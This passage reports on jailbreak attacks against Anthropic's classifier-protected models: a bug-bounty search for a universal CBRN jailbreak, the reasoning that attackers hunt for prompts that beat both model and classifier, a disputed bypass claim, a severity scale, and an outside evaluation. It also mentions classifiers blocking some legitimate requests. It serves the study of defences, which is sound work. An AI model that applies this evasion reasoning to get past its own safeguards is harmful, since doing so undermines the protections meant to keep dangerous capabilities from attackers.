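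There is better evidence that classifiers make attacks harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug-bounty programme in which people tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers, and the paper presents the result as a successful defence. Compared with the 26 minutes in the story experiment, this suggests a much stronger defence, but the attackers also had a much harder goal. In the follow-up tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a response counted as a success only if it scored at least half as well as one from an unprotected model. Such tests provide little evidence about attacks that extract one answer, or a vague one.

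A model and a classifier together stop fewer attacks than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If 10 per cent of attacks beat the model, 5 per cent beat the classifier, and the failures are independent, 0.5 per cent of attacks would beat both. But an attacker will look for prompts that beat both, so the failures are unlikely to be independent in practice.

Anthropic's 2026 models rely heavily on classifiers as a safeguard. According to Anthropic's system card, when Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a dangerous use in cybersecurity, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Shortly after the launch, somebody claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, but Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, which according to SecurityBrief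 UK runs from 0 to 4 and takes into account how much capability an attacker gains and how broadly.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests and found that they resisted most but not all automated attacks. The protection still blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's, because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with greater cybersecurity abilities.
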